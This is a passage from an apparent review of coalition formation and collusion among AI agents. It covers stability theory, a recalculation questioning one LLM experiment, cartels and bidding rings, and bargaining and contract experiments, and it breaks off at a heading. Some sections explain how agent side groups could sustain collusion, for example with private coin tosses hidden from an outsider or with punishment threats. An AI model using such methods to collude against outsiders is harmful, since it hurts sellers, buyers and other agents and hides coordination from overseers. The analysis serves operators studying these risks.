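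Cohen (2026) recounts in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* that, for additively separable preferences, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete. A proposed partition can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The same problem for core stability belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Even when a stable partition is known to exist, it can be hard to find. With symmetric preferences, agents that keep making improving moves will reach one, but they may need an enormous number of moves. Bullinger points to a class of games, which he identified with Kober, where a core-stable partition always exists but is hard to compute.

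These results describe the worst cases. A computer that knows everyone's preferences can easily search the 115,975 partitions of ten agents. An operator is more likely to lack the preferences than the computing power. Cohen studies how to infer them from records of past teamwork, for symmetric preferences and agents that may belong to several groups at once. If the records show what each agent gained from each teammate, Cohen's guarantee requires them to cover the kinds of group that would result when one agent moves, including teams of the size the move would create. If they show only each agent's total gain, the guarantee needs a stricter condition. An operator that has only run its agents in pairs would therefore have little basis for predicting whether a group of three would stay together.

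Bullinger and Kraiczy ask whether instability is typical or only appears in specially constructed examples. In their model, each agent values every other agent at a random number between −1 and 1, drawn independently. As the number of agents grows, the probability that any Nash-stable partition exists tends to zero, because with many groups to choose from, some agent nearly always wants to move.

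The result changes if agents need consent to join or leave a group. Bullinger and Kraiczy give a fast algorithm that, with probability approaching one, finds a partition in which every agent is at least as well off as it would be alone, somebody in its own group would object to its leaving, and somebody in each other group would object to its joining. The groups are small, and their size grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. If agents instead tend to value each other positively, a single group containing all agents becomes Nash-stable in large populations.

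An operator could therefore make groups more stable by giving members a say over who joins and leaves. The same rule would protect a harmful side group from newcomers that might disrupt it. The random model is a poor guide to systems built from copies of one AI model, because the theorem assumes that agents form independent opinions about which partners are useful, and copies are likely to agree.

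### Six language models choosing groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply this theory to language models. They give each agent a score between 0 and 1 in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group S of |S| agents has the value

v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in S) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3,

and each member receives v(S)/|S|. The first term rewards groups whose members have different strengths, and the second is the cost of coordinating.

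Guo and colleagues assume that a language model agent reliably chooses the better of two groups only if its payoff there is higher by more than a margin ε. They estimate ε at about 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. Their proof that a Nash-stable partition exists requires ε to be less than half the smallest difference between an agent's possible payoffs. They put that difference at about 0.08, so none of the three models meets the condition.

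They therefore derive a lower bound that depends on consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again:

probability of a Nash-stable outcome ≥ p^K × q^(M−K) × γ.

Here the agents face M comparisons, of which K are close. An agent repeats its answer with probability p on a close comparison and q on an easy one, and γ is the probability that consistent agents reach a stable partition. With p = 0.86, q = 0.98, K = 5, M = 15 and γ = 0.90, the bound is about 0.35. But this value of γ comes from the experiment itself. The general formula guarantees only 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 0.14. The calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's answers may be correlated.

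The experiment used three models from 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B), with two agents for each. In each episode, the six agents formed groups to answer one question. They saw the current groups and said whether they wanted to switch, and one agent moved per round. An episode ended when no agent wanted to switch, or after 30 rounds, in which case Guo and colleagues counted it as unstable. They ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions, or 2,400 in total.

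| Condition | Reported as Nash-stable | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Each agent joins the group with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| "Coalition-of-Thought" prompt | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Guo and colleagues designed the last prompt, which takes an agent through five steps. The agent lists each member's skills, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each group would perform, considers the effort of coordinating, and states a preference. Guo and colleagues conclude that language models often reach Nash-stable partitions and that consistency matters more than perfect rationality.

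### Recomputing the payoffs

The published scores and value function are enough to work out which partitions are Nash-stable.

| Group size | Coordination cost | Highest payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.91 | −0.04 |

Each of the six agents gets between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone. The best pair, a GPT-4 agent and a Claude agent, gives each member 0.19. Even a pair with perfect scores in all three skills would give each member only about 0.32. Larger groups do worse because costs rise and the best possible average score is only 0.76. Every agent therefore prefers being alone to joining any group, so the partition in which all six are alone is the only Nash-stable partition, and also the only individually stable and the only core-stable one.

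Guo and colleagues present one example of this problem as a success. A GPT-4 agent working alone joins a pair because its mathematical skill would complement their factual knowledge, and the agents then settle into a partition reported as stable. But under the value function, the move reduces the agent's payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

Imprecise choices cannot explain this. Each agent's payoff is at least 0.33 higher alone than in its best pair, and that gap is larger than the largest estimate of ε. By Guo and colleagues' definition, all six agents should reliably choose to be alone.

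The appendices do not resolve the discrepancy. They vary the coordination cost and report average group sizes between 1.7 and 2.5, but none of the settings makes a group worthwhile. Even with no coordination cost, a member of a pair would get at most 0.38, while every agent would get at least 0.66 alone, because adding a partner improves the best scores only slightly and equal splitting halves each member's share. Groups would still not be worthwhile if different questions called for different skills. The lowest score in any skill is 0.55 and the highest is 0.81, so at the standard cost an agent alone would get at least 0.40 and a member of a pair at most 0.22.

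The appendices also report an average of 2.8 groups for six agents. If that average covers all episodes with the Coalition-of-Thought prompt, at most 36% of them ended with every agent alone, because that outcome has six groups and any other has at least one. At least half of the episodes reported as stable would then have been unstable under the stated payoffs.

In two of the comparison conditions, the reported figures differ from what the value function implies. Only one of the 203 partitions of six agents is stable under that function, so a partition drawn at random would be stable about 0.5% of the time, but Guo and colleagues report 28.3%. Agents that always chose the highest immediate payoff should have ended up alone every time, but the reported figure is 52.1%.

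The explanation seems to be that Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking the model about each alternative three times and taking the majority answer, rather than by calculating whether an agent would gain by moving. The 73.2% therefore measures how often all six models said they were content with their groups. The prompt in the appendix includes the members' scores and an instruction to assess coordination costs, but not the cost formula or the fact that members split the value equally. The models could not have known that being alone would leave them best off, so the result is not evidence that they reason badly.

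The smallest payoff difference also appears to be wrong. One GPT-4 agent would get 0.190 with one Claude agent and 0.185 with the other, so the smallest difference is at most 0.005 rather than 0.08. Putting 0.005 into the formula for γ reduces the guaranteed probability of stability from 0.14 to about 0.01. Almost any observed rate would exceed a bound that low. The code may have used different payoffs from the published ones, which would explain some of these discrepancies.

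Models that worked through the five steps gave more consistent answers and settled more often than models that answered a direct question about their preferences. Their groups also answered more accurately, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.72. Guo and colleagues call this accuracy social welfare, but it leaves out coordination costs and any effect on outsiders.

Teams made up only of Claude agents settled in 81.2% of episodes and scored 0.74, while mixed teams settled less often but scored higher, at 0.81. Teams also settled less often as they grew, from 82.3% of episodes with four agents to 57.2% with ten. The 30-round limit may account for part of this decline, because teams of ten took 28.3 rounds on average.

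*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Yiu, also covers coalition formation among language models, but it comes from the same research group and so is not an independent replication. In a better test, researchers would tell the agents how their payoffs depend on the group, include some groups with higher payoffs than working alone, and calculate from those payoffs whether any agent could gain by moving.

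## Theory: joint deviations and their effect on outsiders

The previous two sections took each group's earnings as given. In practice, those earnings depend on what the group does and usually on how outsiders respond. Under Nash equilibrium, the standard test for such situations, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several agents may still gain through a joint deviation, in which they change their strategies together.

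### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

In the stag hunt, two agents each choose between an ambitious job and a safe one. With the payoffs in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026), each gets 1 if both choose the ambitious job and 0.5 if both choose the safe one. If they choose differently, the agent on the safe job gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.1. Both choosing the safe job is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. But if they switched together, each would double its payoff.

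Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, called strong equilibrium, in 1959. A set of strategies passes if no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. In the stag hunt, the ambitious job passes this test, but the safe job fails because all the players would gain by switching together.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the earlier bidding game, for example, two purchasing agents either hold their bids down or outbid each other. Each agent gets a higher payoff by outbidding, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to outbid. This is not a strong equilibrium, because each agent's payoff would rise from 1 to 3 if both held their bids down.

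Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a game of this kind to argue that Aumann's test is too demanding. Once both agents have agreed to hold, either can still outbid and collect 5. Because its own members would break the agreement, it poses no real threat to the equilibrium.

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) had already proposed a weaker test for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. The test counts a joint deviation only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition could gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

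| Game | Each gets at the start | Each gets if both switch | One gets by then switching back alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bidding | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the stag hunt, neither agent would switch back, so the deviation is self-enforcing and the safe job is not coalition-proof. In the bidding game, either agent would switch back, so outbidding is coalition-proof even though it is not a strong equilibrium. The right test for a real system depends on what the agents can commit to. Coalition-proofness is enough if they can only exchange messages, but an operator needs a strong equilibrium if they can sign smart contracts.

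### A pair that gains at a third agent's expense

Neither of these games has an outsider, so a joint deviation only helps the players. Moreno and Wooders also describe a game in which three agents simultaneously choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, agents 1 and 2 each win a penny from agent 3. Otherwise, agent 3 wins a penny from each of them.

If all three agents choose at random, their choices match a quarter of the time. Agents 1 and 2 then lose half a penny each per round on average, and agent 3 gains a penny. This is a Nash equilibrium. If agents 1 and 2 instead agree to both choose heads, they match agent 3 half the time, and everyone breaks even. Compared with random play, agents 1 and 2 are each half a penny better off per round and agent 3 is a penny worse off, while the total is still zero. The agreement is self-enforcing because if either agent chose tails instead,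 it would lose every round.

Agent 3 would eventually notice that the pair always chooses heads, and would switch to tails. The pair can prevent this by privately tossing a coin each round and both following the result. Moreno and Wooders show that this arrangement, with agent 3 still choosing at random, is the game's only coalition-proof equilibrium when agents can coordinate this way. Two AI agents could do the same with a shared random seed. The pair's gain depends on keeping the coin private, because if agent 3 could see the toss, it would choose the opposite side and win two pennies every round.

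Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. Liu and colleagues adapt an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which three agents divide five coins by voting. Each agent votes for a ranking of the three. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the agent at the top gets three coins, the next gets two and the last gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything. In any equilibrium, the worst-paid agent expects fewer than two coins and the next worst-paid expects fewer than three. Both can gain by voting for a ranking that puts the next worst-paid agent first and the worst-paid second, and neither then has a reason to break the agreement. The majority game in the earlier section also had no stable division, even if agents could make binding agreements, whereas in this game they can't make any.

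### Measuring the incentive to deviate together

Since a fully stable arrangement may not exist, Liu and colleagues measure how far a given arrangement falls short of one. They define its coalition exploitability as the largest average gain per member that any coalition could obtain by a joint deviation:

max over S and â_S of (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} E[ U_i(â_S, a_−S) − U_i(a) ].

S is a coalition, a is the list of actions all agents would take if S did not deviate, and â_S is the list of actions its members take when it does. The outsiders' actions, a_−S, stay the same. U_i is agent i's payoff, and E averages over any randomness in the agents' choices.

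Liu and colleagues apply this to a game with the same structure as the bidding game. Each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. If both defect, each could gain 0.4 by cooperating together. If both cooperate, either could gain 0.4 by defecting alone. The lowest possible coalition exploitability is 0.1, which the agents reach by tossing a coin to decide which one cooperates and which one defects. Each then expects 0.5. Either agent could raise its own expected payoff to 0.6 by always defecting while the other followed the coin toss, and the pair could raise both payoffs to 0.6 by always cooperating. The coin toss is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it gives the agents a combined payoff of 1, compared with 0.4 when both defect.

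Averaging over the coalition makes sense if its members can pay each other. If they cannot, the measure may count a deviation that one member would refuse. For example, if a deviation raises one agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 0.5, the average gain is 0.25, but the partner will not take part without compensation. A measure that counted only deviations from which every member gains would avoid this problem, but Liu and colleagues prove that minimising it is intractable even in some small games.

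The algorithm searches for the arrangement with the lowest average-based score by playing two programs against each other. The deviator chooses a coalition and a joint deviation for it to make the coalition's average gain large. The correlator chooses an action for every agent to make that gain small. In each round, each program picks the option that would have done best against all its opponent's past choices, after adding random noise to the scores to keep its choices from changing too sharply. The average of the correlator's choices approaches the most stable arrangement, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

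Finding the best option in each round is the slow part. The algorithm sorts the agents into overlapping clusters, so that any two agents whose actions affect the same agent's payoff share a cluster. It solves each cluster separately for every choice that agents in more than one cluster might make, then joins the solutions that agree. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster rather than with the total number of agents. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth if a standard conjecture about computational difficulty holds. The method therefore suits systems in which each agent deals with a few neighbours, but it saves no time in a single market where every seller affects every other. The running time also rises with the number of coalitions considered.

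Liu and colleagues also tested four common learning methods, in which each agent adjusts its own strategy in response to past payoffs and ignores coalitions. In the stag hunt, all four settled on the safe job, while the new algorithm found the ambitious one. In randomly generated games where each agent interacts only with its neighbours, the learners' coalition exploitability rose as the games grew. This suggests that a side group may have more to gain in large populations of separately trained agents. However, the experiment counted only deviations by one or two agents, and the learners were simple algorithms rather than language models. The measure also takes the largest gain over all pairs, and larger games have more pairs, so some of the rise would occur even if a typical pair gained no more.

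In smaller random games, Liu and colleagues found equilibria, meaning arrangements that no single agent would leave, that were nearly as resistant to joint deviations as the best possible arrangement. The learners in those games settled on less resistant equilibria, which accounted for most of their vulnerability to joint deviations.

A high score does not mean that a joint deviation would be harmful. In the stag hunt it would be an improvement, while in the coin game it would take money from agent 3. The measure also ignores how outsiders respond, which in some markets determines whether a coalition gains at all.

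### Three sellers in one market

Suppose three selling agents offer the same product. The margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 1 − Q, where Q is the total quantity they supply. Each seller chooses its quantity without seeing the others' choices (Cournot competition). A seller that expects the others to supply a total of q earns the most by supplying (1 − q)/2. If all three do this with correct expectations, each supplies 0.25, the margin is 0.25, and each earns 0.0625.

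If two sellers act as one, the market has two decision-makers, the pair and the remaining seller. Each supplies 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111, and the pair has to split its 1/9. If all three sellers act as one, they supply 0.5 and earn 0.25 in total. The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, which equals Q²/2, where Q is the total quantity supplied.

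| Who acts together | Total quantity | Each seller in the group | Each seller acting alone | Buyers | Welfare, buyers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.75 | – | 0.0625 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Two sellers | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.083 | – | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The pair earns less together (0.111) than its members earned separately (0.125), and only the seller left out gains. If the outsider kept its quantity at 0.25, the pair could raise its profit to 0.141 by cutting its combined quantity from 0.5 to 0.375. But the cut raises the margin, so the outsider expands to 1/3 and the pair's profit falls to 0.111. Coalition exploitability holds the outsider's quantity fixed, so it would count the pair's initial cut as a gain.

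The pair could avoid the loss by committing to its old quantity of 0.5. That is also the most profitable quantity it could commit to, so even a binding commitment would only return its profit to 0.125.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, drew attention to this effect. In an earlier version, *Losses from Merger* (1980), they worked it out for any number of identical sellers in a market of this kind. If k of n sellers act as one, their joint profit changes by

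1/(n − k + 2)² − k/(n + 1)².

Any group with fewer than 80% of the sellers loses, so a group of two always loses if any other sellers remain. In a market of twelve sellers, a group of seven loses the most, and only a group of ten or more gains.

This result assumes that sellers choose quantities and that joining forces does not lower their costs. If sellers set prices for products that differ somewhat, outsiders usually respond to a price rise by raising their own prices, and even a pair can gain. An operator should therefore not assume that small side groups are harmless just because they would lose money in this example.

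Salant and colleagues add that sellers outside a cartel always gain more from it than its members do, so each seller would rather let the others form it. In the cartel of all three, each seller earns 0.083. A seller that leaves earns 0.111 if the other two stay together. But those two would then earn only 0.056 each, and they could raise that to 0.0625 by splitting up, which would leave the seller that left with 0.0625 as well. Leaving is therefore profitable only if the remaining pair stays together. A contract that tied two of the sellers together could break up the larger cartel, because it would make leaving profitable for the third.

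No characteristic function can describe this market, because a lone seller earns 0.111 if the other two have formed a group and 0.0625 if they haven't.

### How repetition holds a cartel together

In a single round, promises alone cannot sustain the cartel of three. Each member's quota is 1/6. A member that supplies 1/3 while the others keep to their quotas earns 0.111 instead of 0.083, and the others' earnings drop to 0.056 each.

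If the sellers meet again, they can punish a breach. Aumann, in *Repeated Games*, describes how penalties in later rounds might induce cooperation among players who cannot enforce a contract. The usual threat is to return to competition forever after any breach, an idea that economists trace to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Cheating gains a seller 1/9 − 1/12 = 1/36 once. Each later round of competition then costs it 1/12 − 1/16 = 1/48. The threat works if

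(1/48) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/36,

which means that δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. An operator that replaced all three agents after each round with a probability above 3/7 would then make this threat too weak. A known final round would also make it too weak. Nothing deters cheating in that round, so the threat of later punishment cannot deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

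A cartel is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each seller gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and can gain more by deviating. The same calculation for n sellers gives a minimum δ of (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which is 0.53 for two sellers and 0.75 for ten.

Slow detection weakens the threat too. If the others take L rounds to notice a breach, the cheater collects 0.111 in each round, and the condition for three sellers becomes δ^L ≥ 4/7. With δ = 0.9, the cartel survives a delay of five rounds but not six. Publishing sales figures less often can therefore help prevent collusion. However, agents that trade thousands of times a day may have a δ so close to 1 that a delay of hundreds of rounds would make no difference.

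After a breach, all three sellers would do better to forgive it than to carry out the threat of competing forever, and agents that can still exchange messages may agree to do so. A seller that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep to its quota. Sellers are less tempted to abandon a shorter punishment. Two rounds of competition are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.76, but one round is never enough, because the cheater gains 0.028 by cheating and loses only 0.021 in the round of competition.

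Agents that meet repeatedly will not necessarily collude, since competing in every round is also an equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1996) explain in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that when players care enough about the future, theory typically rules out almost no outcome. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents reach a collusive one.

Outsiders can also upset a cartel in a repeated game. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) study a group of firms that cooperate while one outsider always makes its most profitable response. They find that a larger group can punish cheating more harshly but still has more difficulty sustaining cooperation. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, finds that the prospect of a new entrant can prevent collusion before entry, even in markets where all the firms, including the entrant, could collude afterward.

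### A bidding ring

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three purchasing agents value an item at 10, 8 and 3. Each does best to bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it would pay. The agent with value 10 wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

Now suppose the top two agents form a ring, and the one with value 8 bids nothing. The winner pays 3 and gains 7. The seller's revenue falls from 8 to 3, and the ring gains the difference of 5. Total welfare, including the seller's revenue, stays at 10 because the same agent gets the item. The third agent gets nothing either way. Neither of the other pairs could gain by forming a ring, since the agents with values 10 and 3 would still pay 8, and those with values 8 and 3 would still lose.

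The partner cannot profit from breaking its promise not to bid. To win, it would have to outbid an agent willing to pay 10, and the item is worth only 8 to the partner. Unlike the cartel of three sellers, the ring therefore needs no punishment to keep the partner from taking the item. The partner could profit if the auction required the winner to pay its own bid. The winner would then offer just over 3, and the partner could offer slightly more and gain almost 5.

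The ring's difficulty is dividing the 5. The partner gains nothing by staying out unless the winner pays it, and a payment of 2.5 would leave each 2.5 better off. If payment is due after the auction, the winner may refuse to pay. If the winner pays before the auction, the partner may take the money and bid 8 anyway, which costs it nothing. Two agents that meet in many auctions can solve this problem by making future cooperation depend on payment.

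The agents can also take turns winning, which requires no side payments. But when the agent with value 8 wins, the item goes to the buyer who values it less, and total welfare falls from 10 to 8. A ban on side payments could therefore turn collusion that only moves money from the seller to the agents into collusion that also lowers total welfare.

### Five conditions for a harmful side group

These examples suggest that a harmful side group normally needs five things: a joint gain, a way to agree, a way to divide the gain, a way to enforce the agreement, and outsiders who cannot respond effectively.

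A group does not always gain by acting jointly, as the pair of sellers shows. Agents may still form a group that loses money if they misjudge how outsiders will react, but they have no lasting reason to keep it. An operator that knows the payoffs in a single market or auction can work out in advance which groups would gain.

How agents can agree depends on the game. The colluding agents in the coin game need a private signal, because agent 3 would exploit any signal it could see. The three sellers can collude tacitly if they observe each other's quantities.

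Dividing the gain is easiest when the members are alike. Three identical sellers can take equal quotas. The bidding ring needs payments between members or a series of auctions because only one member wins the item. Dividing the gain is also harder for agents with very different costs or budgets, and bargaining over shares may delay or prevent a group that would otherwise be profitable.

Enforcement can come from repetition, from rules that make cheating pointless (as in the second-price auction), or from a contract. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) proposes agreements under which a player that breaks the agreement destroys part of its own payoff and pays nothing to anyone else. In one example, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and leaves the other with 1. If each agrees to lose 6 whenever it defects, cooperation becomes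 the better choice whatever the other does. Fligler proposes these contracts to secure cooperation, but they would work equally well for a cartel. If each of the three sellers lodged a deposit of 0.03 and forfeited it for exceeding its quota, cheating would be unprofitable even in a single round.

The fifth condition often decides how much harm a group can do. A seller left out of a cartel can expand, a new one can enter, and an auctioneer can set a minimum price. Each response requires the means to act and usually some knowledge of what the group is doing. The auctioneer would recover the full 5 with a minimum price of 8, but it rarely knows the bidders' values, and a minimum above 10 would lose the sale. Buyers who face a cartel of every seller can only buy less. An outsider in a system of AI agents may not know that a side group exists, particularly if it sees only its own results and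 has no record of what it would have earned without the group.

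## Experiments in which AI agents may form groups openly

Theory identifies the groups that could gain and last if agents choose well. Researchers have also run experiments in which the rules openly allow AI agents to form teams or make deals. Few of these experiments provide evidence on all three of the outcomes that matter in each case, which are how the total payoff changed, how unequally the agents shared it, and how the agents outside the group fared.

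### Learning agents that form teams

In 2020, two groups at DeepMind studied agents that learn by trial and error. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues gave each of five agents a weight. Any team with a total weight of at least 15 could win a fixed prize. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a split of the prize. If every proposed member accepted, the agreement was binding and the other agents got nothing. If any member refused, either a new round began or the game ended and no agent got anything.

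An agent's bargaining power in this game depends on how many winning teams need it, which its weight only partly reflects. One example uses the weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which give the following Shapley values.

| Agent's weight | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 6 | 17% | 15% |
| 7 | 20% | 23% |
| 8 | 23% | 23% |
| 9 | 26% | 32% |

The agent with weight 5 cannot win with any single partner, so it has little power. The agents with weights 7 and 8 have equal power, because each can win with the other or with the agent of weight 9.

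Bachrach and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 games and found that, across 20 sets of weights, their average winnings were close to their Shapley values. But when power was very unequal, strong agents got less than their Shapley value and weak agents got more. This also happened when the agents could see everyone's Shapley value, so ignorance of their own power does not explain it. The agents may have failed to find the best strategies for this form of bargaining, partly because they were all learning at once.

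These averages are taken over games in which the winning team gets the whole prize and the other agents get nothing. In the example, the agents with weights 6 and 9 could win together, and so could those with weights 7 and 8. The core is therefore empty, meaning that however the prize is divided, some group could get more by forming its own team. Bargaining stops only because the game ends with the first accepted proposal. In a version where agents had to move across a grid to meet, the strongest agent's share fell when it started further away, because the others had time to form a team without it.

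In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied three-player games with a fixed total payoff, in which two agents can gain only at the third's expense. They generated 1,000 such games at random. In 54% of them, one player could stick to a fixed strategy that put the other two in a social dilemma, where both would gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to or fears that the other won't.

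In one of these games, Odd One Out, an agent wins the whole prize if its choice differs from the other two. Suppose one player always makes the same choice. If the other two each match it three quarters of the time, choosing independently, they each win 3/8 of the prize on average. But agents that learned separately ended up never matching it, so the stubborn player always won the whole prize. If the other two could take turns matching it, they would get half the prize each and leave the stubborn player with nothing.

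Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts with each other in a simple model of economic competition. These agents formed alliances and did better than agents without contracts. In games of this kind, agents may therefore miss a profitable alliance unless they have a way to commit to it. When they form one, the outsider loses as much as the allies gain.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

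Language models can bargain without first practising a particular game, which makes it easier to compare many of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents per game. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together how to spend a shared budget. The experiments varied the number of agents, how much their interests conflicted, and the models' capability, as measured by their ratings on LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

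More capable agents increased the joint gains but also extracted more from weaker agents, which can leave a weaker agent worse off even when the total rises. For example, if replacing one agent with a stronger model raises the total from 10 to 12 but changes the split from 5–5 to 8–4, the weaker agent loses 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee that everyone benefits, and that the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs among existing models.

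A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation against a fair division. For items and treaties, the fair division is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. For shared budgets, it is Lindahl cost sharing, under which agents pay according to how much they benefit. If a project costs 90 and is worth 100 to one agent and 50 to another, they pay 60 and 30. As in the glove market, a different baseline could change how exploitative the same result looks.

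The thesis finds the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games. In the budget game, agents had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. But Zhang and colleagues report that the treaty game is more stable than the other two when agents differ in capability. The measures may differ, but the ranking of the games looks less certain than the main result. Another summary of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that greater capability does not steadily improve results when competition is intense. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help either.

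The games with more than two agents matter most for coalitions, and the thesis describes its results for them as preliminary. These results suggest that a stronger agent's advantage can persist or grow, partly through coalitions and partly through focal points, options that stand out enough for everyone to expect the others to choose them. Theory also allows the opposite result, as in the glove market, where the two weak agents gained by bargaining together against the strong one. To find out which result is more common among language models, researchers would need to compare the same agents with and without the option of forming a side group.

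Capability may also explain less about how agents divide gains than these results suggest. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies a supply-chain bargaining game with private information. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before losses from delay. But they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark, and lost 21–34% of the possible gains to delay. More capable models produced larger total gains, but the division of those gains depended heavily on which company had made each model. In a comparison of 30 models from different companies, some of the apparent effect of capability on the division could therefore come from differences in how the companies train them.

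Agents can achieve similar total gains while bargaining very differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared language models with 216 people and with Bayesian agents, which are programs that update numerical estimates as they learn. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the language models achieved 62% of the highest possible gains and the people 59%. The Bayesian agents achieved up to 80% by making selfish offers, many of which the others rejected. The language models made concessions that other language models usually accepted, whereas people proposed trades that fitted norms of fairness but were rejected more often. An agent that does well with other conciliatory agents could still do badly against an aggressive one, and comparing group totals would not reveal this.

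### Contracts that agents write themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether language models can write agreements that help them cooperate. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing.

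The benchmark has 20 boards on which both agents can finish alone, 20 on which neither can, and 40 on which only Red can. On those 40, Red can finish in six moves with ten chips left and score 70, while Blue scores nothing without Red's help. Suppose Blue needs one red chip to enter a square. If Red gives up a chip for that square, Red's score falls to 65 and Blue gets 75, so Red needs compensation.

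| Outcome | Red | Blue | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Red helps for free | 65 | 75 | 140 | 0.04 |
| Red helps and Blue pays it 20 points | 85 | 55 | 140 | 0.11 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. For two agents, it ranges from 0 when their scores are equal to 0.5 when one agent gets everything. With the payment, both agents do better than they would alone, and inequality is much lower than without cooperation.

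Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds of contract:

- A list of squares for which one agent will pay when the other reaches them. A program makes the payments, and an agent that can't pay scores zero.
- An agreement in ordinary language. Another language model reads the negotiation each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.
- A transfer of up to 20 points when an agent reaches the goal.

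In another version of the game, agents could promise to pay for each other's moves and then break the promise. The six models performed poorly on boards where only one agent depended on the other. Contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. But every model played only against a copy of itself, and one of the six, Qwen-3-235B, also served as the judge. The game has no outsiders, so it cannot show whether agents would use contracts to harm them.

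*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts, mediation, reputation and repeated play as ways to get AI agents to cooperate. Under mediation, agents can let a third party choose for them according to a rule they all know in advance. Six models played four social dilemmas, in every possible match-up. Without any of these arrangements, the models consistently chose not to cooperate. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeated play produced much less cooperation when agents kept changing partners.

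In one three-player game, a side group can benefit an outsider. Each agent can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three. If nobody contributes, each agent has 1, and if all three contribute, each gets 1.5. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the outsider gets 2. The pair raises the total from 3 to 4, but the outsider receives the whole gain. A mediator can solve this problem by contributing only if all three agents have delegated their choice to it.

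In Odd One Out, by contrast, the pair's gain came entirely from the outsider. Side groups could form openly in both cases, so openness does not determine who benefits. Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation increased when they simulated a population in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. This greater cooperation raised total payoffs in their games, but the same pressure could spread a profitable cartel in a market.

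### Paying each agent for its contribution

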